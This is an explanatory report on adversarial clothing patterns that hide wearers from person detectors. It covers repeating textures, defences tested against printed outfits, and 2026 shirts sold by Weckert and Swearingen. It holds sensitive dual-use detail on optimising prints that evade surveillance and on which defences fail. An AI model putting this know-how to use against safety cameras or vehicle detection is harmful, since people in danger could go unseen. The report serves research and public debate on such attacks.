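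For clothing, the researchers tiled the patch three by three before cropping it, so that crops could cross the joins between copies, as in toroidal cropping. They varied the crop size to account for different distances. On a real shirt and trousers, the new repeating pattern had an average attack success rate of 76% from the front and back, compared with 37% for plain toroidal cropping. From the side, the rates were 61% and 46%. Random patterns and ordinary clothes scored close to zero. Because both adversarial patterns repeat, much of the older texture's weakness at long range came from how it was optimized.

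The length of the repeat may have helped too. If the printed clothes kept the scale of the paper patches, each unit was 50 cm wide, about three times the estimate for AdvTexture. Cheng and colleagues did not compare repeats of different lengths.

The paper patch also worked less well close to the camera, which the averages obscure. At another set of distances, its ASR was 39% at 5 metres and 41% at 9 metres, but at least 93% at 15, 21 and 28 metres. The 100% ASR at 50 metres isn't evidence that the patch worked, because the detector missed 98% of people without a patch at that distance. If the clothes behaved in the same way, they would hide the wearer better from a camera across a car park than from one in a shop doorway.

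To handle changes in scale, Yan and colleagues render the wearer at four sizes when training VFACamou. Without this step, its ASR against Faster R-CNN fell from 93.0% to 59.0%. In *Robust Adversarial Patch for Object Detection Using Self-Similarity for Multiscale Attacks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a patch whose structure recurs at different sizes. They intend it to work both at a distance, where it blurs, and close up, where the camera may capture only part of it. An ordinary repeating texture has copies of only one size, but a designer could add self-similarity by filling a long repeating unit with smaller versions of its own shapes.

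Wang and colleagues also list RFA-Tex, a 2026 texture whose paper has "range-flexible" in its title, among the designs that extend a pattern over larger areas of clothing. Nobody has yet published a comparison of RFA-Tex and the Full Distance Attack on the same garment and detector, so it isn't clear which approach to scale works better for a repeating print.

### Motion blur

A moving wearer smears the pattern in one direction. Someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 cm during an exposure of 1/50 second. A smear of length s multiplies wave k by

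sin(πks/P) / (πks/P)

With a 16 cm repeat, the longest wave keeps 95% of its contrast and the third keeps 60%. In poor light, an exposure of 1/10 second would smear the cloth by 14 cm and leave the longest wave with 14% of its contrast. Walking should therefore degrade such a texture little in daylight but could remove most of its detail at night. A swinging sleeve would blur sooner than the chest.

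The AdvTexture re-tests do not report motion blur as a separate condition. FAB-Attack, a 2025 design that Wang and colleagues class as texture-based, is designed to address motion blur and takes the fabric into account. Researchers could measure how blur affects a repeating texture by filming the same shirt at several shutter speeds, with the wearer first standing still and then walking.

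## Nine defences tested against adversarial clothes

Most of the results so far come from detectors with no protection against adversarial patterns. Engineers have proposed many defences, nearly all designed for small patches. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested nine of them against shirts and trousers covered in adversarial patterns. One outfit hid its wearers in most frames with every defence.

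The pattern on these clothes is a placement print. Zhang and colleagues used AdvCaT's rendering pipeline without its camouflage rules, so every spot on the garments has its own pixels and the pattern doesn't have to repeat. Their findings about coverage should also apply to repeating textures, which fill the clothes in the same way. The exact success rates may differ, because a repeating unit has far fewer pixels to adjust.

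### Four kinds of defence

Five of the nine defences search each image for a patch and clean it up before the detector runs. LGS dampens areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. IDBD and Jedi look for small windows with high entropy, meaning unusually varied pixel values. SAC and NAPGuard are networks trained on examples of patches. SAC outlines a patch, completes the outline and removes what is inside it, while NAPGuard draws a box around the patch.

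FNC and APE instead work inside the detector, which computes numbers called features for each part of the image. Patches tend to make these features unusually large. FNC caps them everywhere, while APE caps them only in places that look suspicious.

Adversarial training (AT) changes the detector itself by training it on images altered to fool it. The detector in this study was trained on images with faint noise, which changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, but not on images of printed clothes. The remaining defence, UDF, adds a frame around the image that its designers trained in competition with adversarial patches.

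Large coverage is a particular problem for defences that search for a small odd region. A patch on a plain shirt stands out from the cloth around it, but a fully printed outfit leaves no plain cloth for comparison. Removing the print can also remove most of the visible body, which the detector needs to find the person. Capping features limits the effect of each spot, but an attacker with four times the area can use a weaker signal in more places.

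### Enlarging a single patch

Before making any clothes, Zhang and colleagues ran their patch-size experiment on FNC, a defence that makes no assumption about patch size. Making the patch's edges 50% longer increases its area from about 13% to 29% of the person's bounding box, but adds no pixels for the optimizer to adjust.

Against a patch of the ordinary size, Faster R-CNN had an AP of 37.30% undefended and above 53% with FNC, even when the patch was optimized to beat FNC. With FNC, AP stayed above 60% as patches made without knowledge of the defence grew larger. The patch optimized against FNC quickly became more effective as it grew, until FNC no longer helped.

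So size mattered mainly when the attacker knew about the defence. The experiment covers only one defence, but a broader benchmark is consistent with its result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences on 94 patches and found that the defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the detector less well against them.

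The benchmark also included two certified defences. Their mathematical guarantees hold only for patches up to a preset size and number, so they do not cover a whole outfit. One of the two, ObjectSeeker, tries possible patch positions, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of patches.

### Four outfits and nine defences

For the filmed test, Zhang and colleagues made four outfits. They optimized one against the undefended Faster R-CNN, one against the AT detector, one against FNC, and one against all three together. Two people between 178 and 188 cm tall turned in circles 4 metres from the camera. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), so a lower number means a better defence.

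| Defence | Outfit made for no defence | Outfit made for AT | Outfit made for FNC | Outfit made for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| AT | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
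| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

The abstract gives the ASR against the undefended detector as 96.06%, but the table gives 96.09%. The table is probably right, because all its values fit a test set of 128 frames. An ASR of 96.09% is 123 of 128 frames, and no whole number of frames gives 96.06%.

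Adversarial training (AT) was by far the best defence against clothes made for an ordinary detector. It cut the attack success rate from 96.09% to 5.47%, although the training had used only faint noise. It protected far less against clothes made for the AT detector, which hid the wearer from it in 76.56% of frames but were noticeably less effective against the undefended detector. The outfit made for all three detectors was somewhat less effective against the AT detector, at 64.84%, but lost no effectiveness against the undefended one.

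That outfit also worked against the seven defences that weren't used to optimize it, with an ASR of at least 69.53%. This matters to anyone choosing a defence, but all nine defences protected the same detector. The result doesn't show that the outfit would work against a different detector, and adversarial clothes have often failed to do so.

SAC and NAPGuard, the two trained patch-finders, did not change the detector's scores for any of the four outfits. Presumably they found no patch on the clothes, or at least none whose removal changed a result. But when Zhang and colleagues rendered people in harmless random textures, SAC lowered the detector's AP from 88.52% to 48.46%, probably because it mistook the clothes for patches and erased them.

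Some defences raised the ASR. With Jedi, the ASR of the outfit made for FNC rose from 78.12% to 96.88%. Jedi was the most effective of the nine defences in simulation against the outfit made for all three detectors, but ranked fifth in footage of the real outfit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rendered images being less realistic. Defences that work well on rendered clothes therefore also need to be tested on real ones.

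The defences generally did best when the wearer stood side-on, where the camera sees less of the print. From the front, the outfit made for all three detectors had an ASR above 80% against every defence. Averaged over all angles, its ASR against most defences fell with distance, but it never dropped below 20%. The exception was adversarial training (AT), which did worse at long range, probably because it had made the detector poor at finding small figures. Some of those misses may therefore have had little to do with the clothes.

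### When the print sits slightly off

Zhang and colleagues prepared their placement print for small shifts on the body by adding position jitter to the optimization. If the flat layout of the garments measures w by h, they optimize a slightly larger sheet of

(1 + γ)w by (1 + γ)h

and cut a w by h window from it at a random position in every step. The printed clothes use the window in the middle. With their choice of γ = 0.1, the optimizer therefore prepares for shifts of up to 5% of the layout in each direction.

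When Zhang and colleagues shifted the print in simulation, textures optimized with larger values of γ held up better. They plot these results without listing the numbers, so the loss for a given shift is hard to state exactly.

Position jitter is a limited version of what toroidal cropping does for a repeat. Both take random windows from a larger sheet, but jittered windows start within a small area, equal to 1% of the layout when γ = 0.1. Toroidal cropping draws starting points from the whole unit, after which the pattern repeats. If the unit is 16 cm wide, moving the cloth by 40 cm has the same effect as moving it by 8 cm, a shift already covered during optimization.

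In the digital shift test by Hu and colleagues, their repeating texture kept its strength wherever the crop fell, which fits this account. The test isn't directly comparable with the jitter experiment, because they pasted flat crops onto photographs and attacked YOLOv2. Shifting both kinds of print on the same rendered clothes would show how much tolerance the repeat adds. Jitter also moves the whole layout at once, whereas a real shirt can ride up while the trousers stay in place. A repeating texture should tolerate that too, since it has no planned alignment between the garments.

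### Tests on a true repeat

The patch-finding defences do better against real repeating cloth. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on the original films of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, using 192 frames of each. The paper, which has the same first author as the nine-defence study, also introduces Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), a defence that blurs areas of strong local contrast.

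The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP as a percentage, so here a higher number means a better defence. Hu and colleagues had made both sets of clothes to fool the undefended detector.

| Defence | AdvTexture (repeats) | AdvCaT (does not repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 5.94% |
| LGS | 0.44% | 98.83% |
| NAPGuard | 12.96% | 4.62% |
| SAC | 60.80% | 5.94% |
| Jedi | 80.36% | 92.85% |
| ASD | 85.94% | 18.95% |
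| AT | 99.01% | 100.00% |
| ASD and AT | 100.00% | 100.00% |

SAC did not improve the detector's AP on the camouflage but recovered much of it on the repeating texture, possibly because Hu and colleagues optimized AdvTexture as flat crops, which resemble the patches SAC learned to find. Zheng and colleagues pasted patterns made by the AdvTexture method onto photographs as single patches, and SAC raised AP there too, from 44.41% to 58.75%. With NAPGuard, AP reached about 68%, and 85% after retraining on a larger collection that included patterns of this type. Zheng and colleagues left printed clothes for later work.

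The near-perfect scores for AT need careful interpretation. AP includes boxes at any confidence, so an operator who discards boxes below 0.5 might still miss some of these wearers. The attackers also designed the clothes against undefended detectors.

ASD's calculation is simple enough to do by hand. It converts the image to grey, with brightness from 0 to 1, and takes blocks of four pixels, a and b above c and d. For each block it computes

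h = ½(b + d − a − c), v = ½(c + d − a − b), q = ½(a + d − b − c)

and then the strength √(h² + v² + q²). These are Haar wavelets, which measure contrast between neighbouring areas. A sharp vertical edge with 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right has a strength of 0.6. If the edge fades to 0.55 and 0.45, the strength is 0.1. ASD averages the strengths of neighbouring blocks and blurs the places where the result exceeds 0.17. It repeats the calculation on coarser versions of the image, runs the detector on several blurred copies and merges the boxes.

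An attacker who knows the threshold can use softer contrast. In simulation, repeating textures optimized against ASD lowered AP to 15.86%. Adversarial training (AT) is meant to cover this gap because it protects against faint patterns. Textures optimized against AT alone lowered AP to 29.08%, but those optimized against both defences together lowered it only to 70.08%. This is the best published result against repeating textures designed with knowledge of the defence, though the test was purely digital. The combination takes about two and a half times as long per image as the detector alone.

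The theoretical argument for combining ASD with adversarial training is weaker than the results. Zhang, Chang and colleagues prove that small changes to pixels give small wavelet strengths, then wrongly conclude that small strengths require small changes. Dyeing a white shirt an even grey, for example, changes every pixel a great deal but gives a strength of zero. A low-contrast print could therefore escape ASD while changing the shirt's pixels far more than the noise used in adversarial training does.

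AdvCaT's camouflage colours limit its contrast, and on film ASD alone recovered an AP of only 18.95% against it, compared with 85.94% against AdvTexture. A print that looks ordinary to people can evidently also be harder for this kind of defence to find. LGS had the opposite result, so the advantage depends on the defence.

These studies also give a rough estimate of how much repetition affects the attack. Against an undefended Faster R-CNN in simulation, the free texture of 2025 left an AP of 0.03% and the repeating texture 0.21%, a negligible difference. Against adversarially trained detectors, with textures optimized to fool them, the free texture left 5.97% and the repeating texture 29.08%. Repetition may therefore weaken the attack when the detector is hard to fool. But the 2026 detector had trained on noise twice as strong, which could explain some or all of the gap.

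### Could the repeat give the cloth away?

No published defence seems to use the repetition itself as a cue. ASD measures contrast, so it would treat a repeating and a non-repeating print alike if their contrast matched. *AntiStyler* (CVPR 2026) masks pixels with a "random" style. *PBCAT* (2025) describes adversarial training against physical attacks and criticises most earlier defences for covering only patches.

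Finding a repeat is an old problem in image processing. *Periodicity Extraction using Superposition of Distance Matching Function and One-dimensional Haar Wavelet* (2013) describes a way to extract the repeating unit of a texture and checks the result by tiling the unit to rebuild the texture. The basic idea is to compare an image I with a shifted copy of itself:

d(s) = average of (I(x) − I(x + s))²

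On flat cloth that repeats every 16 cm, d falls close to zero at shifts of 16 cm, 32 cm and so on. On a worn shirt, the spacing varies. A unit facing 45 degrees away from the camera looks only 11 cm wide, and folds distort it further, so a defence would have to search small areas separately. It would also need at least two copies of the unit in view. A short repeat like AdvTexture's provides them, but a 69 cm repeat like woodland camouflage's does not fit twice on a shirt front.

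The greater difficulty is that ordinary prints repeat too. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, 1,000 of them wearing checks, stripes or florals and one wearing a repeating adversarial texture. A detector that flagged every repeating pattern and nothing else would raise 1,001 alarms, 1,000 of them false.

False alarms matter less if the system only blurs the print and runs the detector again. Zhang, Chang and colleagues make this argument for ASD: the pattern on a T-shirt is usually unimportant for recognising a person, so blurring a harmless one does little damage. A defence could likewise use repetition to choose which areas to blur. It could also average the visible copies to get a clearer picture of the repeating unit and compare that with known adversarial patterns, so that most checks and florals would not be blurred.

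An attacker could respond with a pattern that never repeats. AdvTexture's generator can also produce such patterns, and in the photograph tests they kept most of the repeating pattern's effect.

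## Patterned shirts offered to the public in 2026

In August 2026, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert began selling a bright button-down shirt whose pattern he had trained with the published code for AdvTexture. The same month, the American security researcher Bill Swearingen was raising money on Kickstarter for clothes with patterns from his project noRecognition. Weckert wants people to see his shirt, which is an artwork about surveillance, while Swearingen hopes to make a scarf that nobody would notice.

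### How Weckert made his pattern

Weckert (2026), in *Digital Camouflage*, writes that he trained the pattern with the open-source system of Hu and colleagues. He also credits the nine-defence study by Zhang and colleagues and the work on walking sequences by Zhou and colleagues. In a text of the same name on the art site CreativeApplications.Net (2026), he writes that the computer generates a pattern, shows the detector the pattern on a person, measures the detector's confidence and adjusts the pattern, repeating these steps until the confidence falls below the threshold. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* compares this to trial and error. If Weckert used the code as published, the search was more directed than trial and error, because the code uses gradient descent.

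Finding the colour patterns takes a lot of computing. In *KI-Videoüberwachung in Berlin*, Fleckenstein (2026) describes visiting Weckert's studio, where a fan at the open window was cooling several computers running at full capacity.

Weckert doesn't say which version of YOLO the detector is. YOLO has many versions, and the AdvTexture shirts often lost much of their effect on detectors they weren't made for, so it's unclear which versions Weckert's pattern works against.

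He told Dezeen that the pattern needs both its colours and its shapes. He said the saturated colours trigger strong responses in the network's early layers, while the overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. This is plausible, but he describes no test that separates the two effects. Testing a grey version of the same print would be an easy first step.

It is also unclear whether the print repeats. The full method of Hu and colleagues ends by tiling a small unit across the cloth, but their generator can also produce texture that never repeats, and Weckert doesn't say which he used. Yanko Design's *AI Surveillance Cameras Can't See Through This Jacket* calls the print a "continuous, generative pattern", which could describe either, because a well-made repeat has no visible joins.

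### What people have seen the shirt do

*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) gives the clearest first-hand account. Koebler stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen, where the software drew a green box around him and labelled him a person. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he moved the shirt away, and disappeared again when he put it back.

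The person, camera and place stayed the same throughout, so something about holding up the shirt affected the detector. But Koebler held the shirt rather than wearing it. A shirt held up to a camera faces it squarely and covers the clothes behind it and perhaps part of the arms. Repeating the demonstration with a plain shirt would show how much of the effect came from the print.

Weckert also filmed the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square in Berlin. In his demonstration, the detector puts boxes around the passers-by but not around the wearer. The other boxes show that the detector was working and could find people in that scene. *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras* (Edwards, 2026) describes the same result.

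Neither demonstration gives a success rate. Measuring one would require counting the frames in which the detector found the wearer, over a full turn and at several distances. The 2022 AdvTexture shirt worked almost every time from the front but much less well from the side or from 7 metres away, so a short film from the front could make a similar shirt look more effective than it is. Weckert labels some of the pictures on his page as AI-generated, so those are not evidence that the shirt works.

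Weckert writes that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that "no pattern can defeat every system under every condition". He also says that the shirt is neither a tool for evading the police nor a promise of anonymity. He makes a stronger claim once in his text on CreativeApplications.Net, where he calls the wearer "in effect, invisible to the machine". On his own site he limits the claim to his tests with YOLO.

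Nobody outside the project at Kottbusser Tor can check whether the shirt works on the cameras there, which is part of Weckert's complaint. Reuter (2026) also reports in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt* that the shirt's effect on that system is unknown.

### Swearingen's simulated tests

Swearingen, who runs the security company SIXCYBER in Kansas City, explained his method to Wilmore (2026) in *No Recognition*. He starts with pictures of people in plain clothes, replaces the cloth with a generated pattern, and compares how the detectors respond. The software sometimes misses the whole person and sometimes detects the person but not the face. He estimated that the search would have taken about seven years on his home computer. A local start-up programme paid for a machine that cut this to three months.

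*Білл Свірінген винайшов візерунки для свого одягу, що роблять камери спостереження сліпими* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) cites a TechCrunch interview in which Swearingen put the total at about 31 million tests and said he could now produce patterns on demand.

The project's research side, DarkCogswell, uses two groups of computers, according to the radio blog hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026). One group adjusts patterns by gradient descent. The other uses reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the patterns that score best. Swearingen tests the results on 11 models: five person detectors, four face detectors and two networks that match faces to identities.

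One of the person detectors is a version of YOLOv5 taken from the software of a commercial surveillance camera. It is an unusually realistic target, since most researchers have to assume that real cameras behave like the public models. In simulation, patterns covering the whole garment hid the person from this detector in 148 of 240 trials (61.7%), compared with 90% for the ordinary version of YOLOv5. If the same pattern produced both results, even two versions of one detector can differ considerably in how easily they are fooled.

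The trials sensibly used people who had played no part in the optimization. With 240 independent trials, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 6 percentage points either way. It would be wider if the trials reused the same few people.

DarkCogswell also compares each pattern with a solid black garment of the same size, because clothing can hide part of the body whatever is printed on it. In hamradio.my's example, if black clothing hides the person in 10% of trials and the pattern does so in 65%, 55 percentage points are attributed to the pattern. But hamradio.my gives no black-garment score for the 148 trials, so it isn't clear how many of those misses the pattern caused. A random print in equally bright colours would be another useful control, because comparing with black cloth doesn't test whether any brightly coloured shirt would have worked as well.

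The software checks that patterns can tile, so a textile printer can repeat them across a roll. Matching edges don't ensure that every crop is effective, so tiling alone doesn't make these patterns repeating textures in the sense of AdvTexture. According to hamradio.my, large repeating tiles work better over a range of distances. The site gives no figures, but large shapes do remain visible under more blur.

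### A car instead of a shirt

In June, Swearingen told Wilmore that most of his work was still in simulation and that he hoped to hold real-world demonstrations by August. The first public test took place in August at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. TechSpot reports that Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, a surveillance company. Swearingen said afterwards, "We proved it was effective."

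Even a complete success with the car would be little evidence that the pattern works on a shirt, because a car's panels are rigid, so the pattern doesn't crease or swing, and the target is a vehicle rather than a person. For noRecognition clothing, Swearingen therefore has only numbers from simulated clothes. Weckert has demonstrated a shirt made of real cloth, but without numbers.

The publicity made stronger claims than this, with Fast Company Middle East describing a clothing line with patterns "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models". Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, says more cautiously that the patterns can hinder some surveillance algorithms. The Kickstarter campaign had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

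### When the software changes

Critics of such clothing argue that it won't work for long. Reuter points to the Covid pandemic, when face recognition at first struggled with masks and then improved. Companies could adapt their systems to patterned shirts in the same way. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, clothes designed to fool an ordinary detector were already almost useless against one that had undergone adversarial training.

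A maker can respond with a new pattern, as Swearingen's on-demand method would allow, but shirts already sold keep the old one. Camera companies also have an advantage because they can buy a shirt and test their software on it, while the maker often has no way to test against that software.

### The Hawaiian shirt

Edwards compares Weckert's design to "an extremely loud Hawaiian shirt", and Oddity Central's *World's Ugliest Hawaiian Shirt Was Designed to Make You Invisible* (2026) makes the same comparison. Koebler describes it as "flowery, blurry globs of green and pink".

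The jokes are useful evidence about how Weckert's shirt looks. Big, bright flowers are normal on a Hawaiian shirt, so even people who find his version ugly can recognise it as a familiar kind of clothing. Weckert used AdvTexture, which came last for naturalness when 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts. His shirt may seem more natural because its colours look more like a print, or because people expect wild patterns on a short-sleeved summer shirt. These are only guesses, and journalists' reactions are a poor substitute for ratings because the journalists know what the shirt is for.

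The shirt looks like a known kind of shirt, but people still notice it. The Saudi newspaper Okaz says the colours attract the attention of everyone nearby and keep the wearer from blending into a crowd. That suits Weckert, who calls the shirt a "visible signal" that not everyone agrees to let machines read them.

Swearingen would consider a pattern that looks obviously strange a failure. He told Wilmore that his early patterns looked that way, and that he now wants to sit next to someone in one of his scarves and have no idea what it does. The loss function that hamradio.my describes has terms for hiding the person, smoothing the print and keeping to printable colours, but none for resembling ordinary cloth. Swearingen could still pick the most normal-looking patterns from the many that his search produces, but it is unclear whether those would also be among the most effective.

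### Earlier prints that add false detections

Some older designs instead give the software more to find. HyperFace prints contain patterns that a face detector mistakes for faces. Designer Kate Rose's label, Adversarial Fashion, uses patterns that software mistakes for number plates. Digital Trends describes the label's clothing as meant to confuse machines rather than people. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* says these clothes help the wearer be identified as a number plate "instead of a person", but a false plate doesn't by itself stop software from detecting the wearer as a person.

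Repetition suits this approach because each copy of a motif is another chance to produce a false detection, and it doesn't matter much if some copies fail. Hiding the wearer is harder, because the shirt fails if the detector draws even one good box around the person.

The Italian company Cap_able makes knitwear meant to get the wearer misidentified. The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* reports that its founder, Rachele Didero, designed the patterns to confuse face recognition software. Cone Magazine mentions that a camera can still recognise the wearer when only the face is in the picture.

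### Privacy and public safety

Weckert objects to software that sorts everyone's behaviour in a public square into normal and suspicious. He told Koebler that the cameras can detect someone lying on the ground, so a homeless person could trigger a police response. Verfassungsblog's *Try harder hilft selten* (2026) criticises the Berlin law behind such cameras as a massive intrusion on people's right to control information about themselves, and as vague and lacking evidence of effectiveness. Weckert goes further and writes that cameras rarely prevent crime and mostly move it elsewhere, but he cites no studies.

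Swearingen became interested in the subject when he was thinking of going to a protest and worried that cameras could be used to list those who attended. He is concerned that private companies can track people's movements and sell the data without a warrant, but he doesn't object to cameras themselves and accepts that they can help after a crime.

The Berlin authorities want the software to improve safety at vulnerable sites and relieve staff, as heise's *Surveillance in Berlin* reports. The politician Stefan Evers wants it to alert police to dangerous situations as they happen, according to the OECD's *Berlin Politician Advocates Expansion of AI-Powered Video Surveillance* (2026). Berlinboxx's *KI-gestützte Videoüberwachung in Berlin* (2026) reports that the city's Jewish Museum, which already needs a heavy police presence, has shown great interest in the technology. A visitor the software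 can't detect is a serious problem for such a site. If an alert depends on finding a person first, the system might also miss someone in a patterned shirt who has collapsed or is under attack.

The American research institute SwRI, which has developed "Bohemian-style" patterns that fool detectors, warns that someone could place such patterns near roads to disrupt vehicles that rely on object detection. A car that detects pedestrians by camera alone might also miss a person in adversarial clothes, though the print would not affect radar or laser sensors.

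Swearingen's reply to worries about criminals is that they can already wear masks. This is only a partial answer, because a mask hides the face but the detector can still find the person. The camera still records everything, though, so police who know where and when to look can watch the footage, but they lose the automatic alert and the quick search.

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) warns that people who wear the clothes for protection could be in great danger if an attack doesn't work as its makers claim. A protester in such a shirt would usually have no way of knowing that a camera had detected them. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier suspects that clothing sold to defeat face recognition is "mostly security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.
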